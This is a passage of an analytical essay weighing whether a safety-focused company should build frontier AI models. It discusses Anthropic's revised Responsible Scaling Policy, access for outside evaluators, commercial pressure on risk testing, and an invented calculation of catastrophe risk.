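Findings might instead persuade governments to act, which was one of Anthropic's original reasons for working at the frontier. By its own account, this has gone badly. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, the evidence would convince other companies and governments. But it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

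This honest assessment weakens the case for building frontier models. Anthropic had the newest models and full access to them, but still couldn't produce evidence that settled the question. Faster and better studies would help, but building another frontier model wouldn't speed them up.

### Does a cautious builder improve the others?

A cautious developer might also set an example. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that such frameworks helped inform later laws in California, New York and the EU. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticizes the revised policy but credits Anthropic with this influence.

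It is harder to say how much of this required a frontier developer. METR, which builds no frontier models, helped develop the idea and promoted it. But METR couldn't put the policy into practice, and other developers may have paid more attention to a competitor than to a non-profit. The lead author also expected competition for a good reputation to help, since a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set itself.

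A company's example can influence others for better or worse. The lead author hopes that other companies will make changes like those in Anthropic's 2026 revision. If the critics are right that the revision weakened Anthropic's promises, companies that follow it could weaken theirs too.

It is also not always clear which company is more cautious. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. The following month, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, starting with businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this to Anthropic's earlier restricted release of Mythos. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example,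 or both companies may have responded to the same danger in the same way.

A cautious developer can also give outside evaluators access to its frontier models, which they need to study them. This would be a strong reason to want such a developer if no other company granted access, but several have. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's early-2026 pilot, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research. METR's predecessor was already testing both GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, so OpenAI did not wait for a more cautious rival to grant access first.

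Competition may still have widened this access, since Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators within a day. Evaluators can also cite Anthropic's more generous terms when they negotiate with other developers. Having at least one generous developer at the frontier therefore helps, but a new developer would add much less because the example now exists and evaluators are already short of staff.

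### A calculation

An invented example shows how large these benefits would have to be. Suppose three developers each have a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, after whatever testing they do. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%,

or about 6%, which is also the sum of the three.

A fourth developer now builds a model that would carry the same 2% risk. It tests the model thoroughly and removes 80% of the risk, leaving 0.4%. The total risk is now about 6.4%, whereas it would have stayed at 6% if the company hadn't built the model.

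Entry reduces total risk only if the fourth developer also lowers the others' combined 6% risk by more than 0.4 percentage points, or one-fifteenth. It might do so by sharing its methods or setting an example.

Outside testers could also work with the three existing developers. If this cut those developers' risk by a tenth, it would lower the risk by 0.6 points without anyone having to build another model.

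| Scenario | Risk from the first three | Risk from the fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 6.0% | – | 6.0% |
| A fourth developer enters but does not influence the others | 6.0% | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| A fourth developer enters and cuts the others' risk by 5% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| A fourth developer enters and cuts the others' risk by 10% | 5.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| Outside testers cut the others' risk by 10%; nobody enters | 5.4% | – | 5.4% |

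To do better than these outside testers, the fourth developer would have to cut the others' risk by more than one point, or about a sixth. That would offset its own 0.4 points of risk and exceed the testers' 0.6-point reduction.

The example leaves out faster competition. If the fourth company's arrival leads the others to hurry, and each one's risk rises from 2% to 2.2%, that adds another 0.6 points and brings the total to about 7%. Those 0.6 points are more than the newcomer's own model adds.

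It also leaves out customers. Suppose half of the three developers' combined 6% risk comes from customers' use of their models, and the newcomer attracts a fifth of those customers. The three developers' risk then falls by 0.6 points, and entry lowers the total to 5.8% if the newcomer's own 0.4% already includes the risk from the customers it attracts. This may be the best argument for a careful company to compete, and it doesn't depend on needing a model to test. The argument fails if the newcomer mostly attracts people who would otherwise not have used such a model. Attracting customers also doesn't reduce the other half of the developers' risk, which comes from theft, internal use and testing.

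The amount by which outside testers would reduce risk is also uncertain. Developers have to give them access and act on what they find, and a generous fourth developer might persuade the others to do so. The risks may also not be independent, since one technique for defeating safeguards could work on all four models. Either option could be better with different numbers, but in every case the fourth developer has to count the risk of its own model before it claims credit for testing it.

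### Who judges the results?

The calculation assumes that the fourth developer tests honestly and acts on the results. But a developer makes money by releasing models, and it employs the people who test them. Axios reports that in August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI later postponed its listing to 2027. A bad test result shortly before a listing could cost a company and its employees a lot of money.

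Anthropic's lead author on the revision would handle this conflict by seeking the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", and doesn't value the business goals for their own sake. If a rule is burdensome and achieves little, employees may follow its letter while ignoring its purpose, and people may turn against safety measures in general. This concern is reasonable, but the company estimates both the risk and the business pain, and the business pain affects it much more directly than it affects the public.

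Strict rules can also distort the tests. The lead author writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that risk assessment at Anthropic seemed "subject to distortive pressures" as the company prepared for the higher levels of its old policy. If a test result could force a company to stop, the people interpreting it have a reason to find it reassuring. Anthropic dealt with this partly by loosening the rule. It could instead have kept the rule and let someone else interpret the results.

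OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 shows that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what a company does. But a company gets public credit for a model it visibly withholds, and outsiders rarely learn of cases where it went ahead despite a worrying result.

### How long do promises last?

The fourth step relies on trusting a safety-focused developer, which is justified only if the developer stays safety-focused. The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best available evidence on whether that happens, because the company made unusually specific promises and later explained in detail why it changed them.

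The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic wrote that the system implicitly required it to pause training temporarily "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

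The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress on them. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. On the last point, a RAND report describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.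 It deserves some credit for changing the policy openly instead.

The lead author's defence is more forceful. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and the lead author saw no way to have the required protections ready in that time without something like a pause, possibly for years. The lead author thinks stopping alone would be a mistake if others continued, and that other people would probably see a pause as crying wolf while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous. The lead author can imagine a future in which Anthropic should pause to sound the alarm, but doesn't want the company to promise this in advance.

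Critics object that people had relied on the promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and almost always added that outsiders should hold it to that. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself. The lead author replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the lead author accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

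METR's 2023 post allowed a developer to continue when others would not stop, provided it told its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. The lead author would now tone down that language because it was based on the assumption that tests would reveal a clear line between safe and dangerous. That assumption looks wrong, but without the admission, a company can continue through a long period of uncertainty and never have to say publicly that it considers its own work unsafe.

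The revision may be the better policy, but it weakens the argument for building. A cautious developer's power to withhold a model matters most when withholding is expensive and rivals are moving ahead, and the lead author thinks Anthropic should not bind itself to stop under those conditions. If a cautious company and a less cautious one would both continue in that situation, the public gains less from having the cautious one at the frontier, though it would still gain from better filters, monitoring and reports.

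The newer goals have already changed too. On 5 May, ten weeks after publishing the policy, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of an ambitious security research project from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted to spend the resources on more ordinary security improvements first. The same day it decided not to set a new goal on data retention, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. Both decisions may have been sensible, and Anthropic recorded them publicly, but they show how easily a company can change a promise when nobody else has to agree.

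### Starting a developer and running one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three decisions as one: whether to found a frontier developer, whether an existing developer should test its models, and whether it should build its next model.

Testing is the easiest part to justify. A company that has trained a frontier model has already created a danger to people who had no say in the matter, as Hugging Face discovered. The company has a duty to find out how large the danger is and reduce it, whatever its reasons for building the model, even if it cares only about profit. That duty doesn't give it a reason to train another model.

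Founding a new developer in order to test its models is the hardest to justify. The founders would be adding a new danger, and by late 2026 several frontier developers were already letting outsiders test their models. In the early 2020s, when there were fewer developers and almost no outside testing, a founder could more reasonably have expected to change the industry's habits. Whether or not that was a good reason then, another company couldn't have the same effect now.

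An existing developer deciding whether to build its next model is somewhere in between. In the invented example, suppose the fourth developer has already cut the others' risk by a tenth. If its influence would last after it stopped, because it had become law or ordinary practice, stopping would remove the 0.4 points of risk that its own models add. If the others would return to their earlier practices, stopping would still remove those 0.4 points, but the others' risk would rise by 0.6. California's law would outlast any one company, while a rival's voluntary promise to match Anthropic's terms for evaluators might not.

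The developer can delay its next model without closing down, and can keep testing its current models and hosting evaluators in the meantime. OpenAI itself has written that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Engadget. Testers can learn less about the frontier from a developer that has fallen behind it, but a short delay seems manageable. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable systems in September, resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, and still released a new flagship model in November. This is weak evidence about a pause of a year or more, which would give rivals time to release several new models.
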